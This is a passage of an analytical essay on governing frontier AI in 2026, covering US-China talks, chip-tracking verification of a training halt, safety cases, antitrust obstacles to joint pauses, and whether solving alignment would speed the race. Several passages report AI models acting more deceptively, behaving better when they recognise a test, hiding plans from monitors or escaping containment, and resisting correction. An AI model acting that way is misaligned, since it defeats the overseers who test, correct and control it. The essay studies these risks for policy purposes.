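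Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. This is very different from the dismissive attitude of 2024. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Trump favoured minimal safeguards on AI but said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem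 hovořil*.

A promise to keep a human involved requires little sacrifice and is almost impossible to check, since a commander who approves every machine recommendation without reading it would technically be keeping the promise. It also does nothing to slow AI development.

### Checking a halt through the chips

A promise to stop training large models would be easier to check, because training them takes huge numbers of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, monitor their power use and compare their records with the work the owner has declared. They could also rerun a sample of that work to see whether the results match.

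MIRI researchers have proposed an international agreement against superintelligence that relies on this kind of check. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing used for training, track chips and verify their use, and ban research that would make the caps easier to evade. The researchers concede that new training methods could weaken the scheme and that governments do not yet have the political will for it. The United States and China announced nothing close to it in 2026.

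Chips doing reinforcement learning can look much like chips serving customers, because in both cases the model spends most of its time carrying out tasks. Inspectors might therefore have to look closely at data centres full of trade secrets, and the companies have not given full access even to the evaluators they invited. If work halted at known sites, someone could still suspect that it had moved elsewhere, as Smirnov could argue in 1970 about an empty American laboratory.

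American export controls would make these checks easier by leaving fewer advanced chips in China to count, but they also make the checks harder by giving China a reason to produce its own chips, which inspectors could not trace through American sales records. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, an effort he thought was "probably many years behind". If he is right, competition from China is a weaker reason for American companies to refuse a pause of a few months, although clever methods can partly make up for worse chips.

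A trained model is also much easier to hide than a bomb, because it consists of digital files. Vermeer notes that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons focused on things inspectors could track, such as nuclear material, tests and missiles, because nobody could take back a secret once it was out. Someone who steals a trained model can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it, so checking chips works best before a model exists.

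### What a safety case can measure

The physicists of 1942 could work out whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they understood the forces involved. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a trained model will behave, so some have turned to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them first. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" here means that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

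The argument starts from a claim, for example that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, perhaps that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it tried, and that staff could stop it in time. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as the results of a team's attempts to break out of the system. A reviewer can challenge any of the evidence, or argue that the smaller claims could all be true while the main one is false.

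LA-602, the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere, was structured much like a safety case, but its main claim rested on one ratio, and the physicists could deliberately overestimate the danger at each step. Nobody knows how to put a comparable upper limit on what a capable AI system might do. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, while nitrogen nuclei behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. The physicists' argument covered every bomb they could imagine building, but a safety case covers one system in one setting, so developers may have to make a new one when they build a more capable system.

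OpenAI acknowledged some of this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack. It argued that the industry should require structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". The company admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

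OpenAI also recommended tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, checks on whether models can tell when someone is testing them, and monitors that can automatically pause a training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. Mowshowitz wasn't sure they would be enough but thought a company that fully applied them would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

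By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was demanding stronger evidence during training. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that these requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. But the layers may not fail independently, which is also the weakness in Fouchier's argument about his flu laboratory. A model capable enough to escape its container may also be good at hiding its plans from the monitor.

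These tests can still change decisions, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI also found to be more deceptive than its predecessor. But the company learned only that one model behaved worse than another. Gryphon Scientific's earlier work on flu viruses had a similar limit.

Safety cases would also be more convincing if someone other than the developer judged them. OpenAI's own safety group may review its decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board can oversee them. Nuclear power operators normally have to satisfy an outside regulator.

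Disagreement about the danger also makes a joint halt less likely. Vermeer thinks the 1974 moratorium worked partly because a fairly small group of researchers shared norms and broadly agreed that the risks were real. He does not think this is true of AI. He concluded in 2024 that a moratorium without such agreement was unlikely to succeed, though a serious incident might change that. The Hugging Face attack, which may have been a partial test of his prediction, led two companies to pause some of their work but did not produce a common halt or a law.

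### Private money and a few chip makers

American officials could restrict flu research because the government paid for it. Private investors fund AI companies, so no official could stop a new model by withholding a grant.

Computing chips give governments more control. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. The US government could similarly control early nuclear work through its materials, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all the country's fissionable material. Vermeer thinks elements of nuclear governance could suit AI if it turns out to be very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor.

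The US government already restricts access to chips to slow China down. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. But the government has not used this power against American developers. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Trump has said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Restraint through funding worked on flu research once officials feared the research itself, but the current administration seems to fear losing the AI race more than it fears AI.

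That may change. The Republicans lost ground in the November elections, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this cannot wait until 2027.

A government that controlled all the chips could also abuse that power. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how nuclear secrecy after the war blocked legitimate research and hindered responsible private investment, and how officials used it against scientists whose politics they disliked. The secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs. Vermeer adds that the US government failed to stop the spread of encryption software and ran into free speech protections when it tried. AI models whose weights anyone can download pose a similar problem.

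Companies that agreed to slow down together might also break American antitrust law, because an agreement between competitors to produce less can look like a cartel. A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that kept engineers from competing on price, although their professional society argued that such competition would endanger the public. Agreeing on safety standards is less legally risky than agreeing on a release schedule, and Congress could remove the doubt by passing an exemption or setting the limits itself. Until it does, company lawyers have a reason to advise against a joint pause, and companies that don't want one can use the legal risk as an excuse.

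### Why AI is expensive to give up

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas lists features that seem to have helped people abandon technologies in the past. Some projects needed years of work with an uncertain reward and no profitable product along the way. Others had one strong institution in charge, or faced public dislike. He thought in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker in AI.

His point about profit has grown stronger since. Mirror bacteria offered no income during development, whereas AI companies sell each model while they build the next, and a company that stopped would lose customers as well as its lead. Aidinoff and Kaiser give a related reason for doubt, arguing that voluntary moratoria have rarely if ever been enough once a technology has left the laboratory. The biologists stopped before they had products, but millions of people were already using ChatGPT when the Future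 of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023.

Public dislike of AI may be growing, though a limit could succeed without it. Like the 1974 signatories, AI developers could halt only part of their work. They could stop training the most capable models but keep selling the ones they have. That would cost far less than closing, but it would stop the work that investors value most.

### Would solving alignment remove a brake?

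Suppose developers learned to build AI systems that reliably did what they intended. That sounds like a plain gain in safety, but there is an argument that it could make the world more dangerous. It has four premises:

1. Companies and governments compete so hard that they will build AI as fast as they think is safe for them.
2. Fear of misaligned AI is one of the few things that slow them down.
3. A convincing solution to alignment would end that fear.
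4. Misuse, war and other dangers would remain, and a faster race would make them worse.

The events of 2026 partly support the premise about fear. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses followed misbehaviour by their own models. If GPT-6.1 Astra had done well in tests, OpenAI would presumably have released it in October.

Mowshowitz gives a reason to accept the premise about the remaining dangers. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he argues that even if developers solved alignment in every useful sense, competition would push people to give AI systems more and more authority, because a company that kept humans involved in its decisions would lose to one that did not. People could gradually lose control this way even if no AI system disobeyed them.

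The recombinant DNA rules are the nearest precedent for limits that weaken as fear does. The NIH loosened its guidelines as evidence of safety came in, until most experiments were exempt or needed only low containment, though scientists with NIH funding still had to follow the guidelines. These dealt with accidents. When scientists stopped worrying about accidents, there were no comparable rules for misuse, even though Soviet scientists were by then trying to use the same techniques to make weapons.

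The comparison is imperfect because the biologists found that the danger had been small all along, whereas AI developers would have solved a real problem and left others in place. Some limits on the biologists' work also outlasted the fear. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the Cambridge law of 1977 went beyond the NIH guidelines by creating a local biohazards committee and requiring regular laboratory inspections. Biotechnology companies then flourished in the city. Because the Cambridge rules were law, scientists could not end them just by changing their minds.

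Some rough arithmetic, which is again only an illustration, shows how much depends on the rival. Suppose that misaligned AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if anyone builds advanced AI, and that solving alignment would cut this to 0.1 per cent. Let m be the chance of some other, equally bad catastrophe from AI, which solving alignment does not change. A cautious developer, who worries only about misalignment, stops for now. Its rival goes ahead with probability q. If someone solves alignment, the cautious developer builds too. The chance of a catastrophe is:

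- **Before alignment is solved:** q × (0.1 + 0.9m)
- **After alignment is solved:** 0.001 + 0.999m

Solving alignment makes the world more dangerous only if m is above about 47 per cent when q is 90 per cent, about 9 per cent when q is 50 per cent, and about 1 per cent when q is 10 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest where fear already stops nearly everyone. But in AI, pauses have lasted weeks or months and rivals have kept releasing models, so solving alignment would remove little restraint.

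The calculation favours solving alignment in one respect, because it assumes a faster race does not raise m. But it also assumes that the cautious developer ignores other dangers, which real developers do not. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and it might well have done so even if its models were perfectly obedient. Fear of misuse seems to limit who gets a model more than it slows training, so it would only partly replace the lost restraint. Developers would also still fear their rivals, which would push them to go faster.

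Misaligned AI also seems the worse danger, because a system that resists correction could stop people from fixing other problems. An AI system that reliably obeys can help catch criminals or check a treaty, but it can also help a dictator, so solving alignment would not settle whose orders it should follow. On balance, the argument gives little reason to hold back alignment research, but good reason not to rely on fear of misalignment as the only source of restraint.

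A greater worry is that developers will stop being afraid before they have solved the problem. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce the same misplaced confidence as the biologists' weakened host bacteria, and investors would be eager to share it. Lawmakers who want limits that outlast the fear would have to write them now, to cover misuse and to require outside inspection, as Cambridge did for its laboratories.
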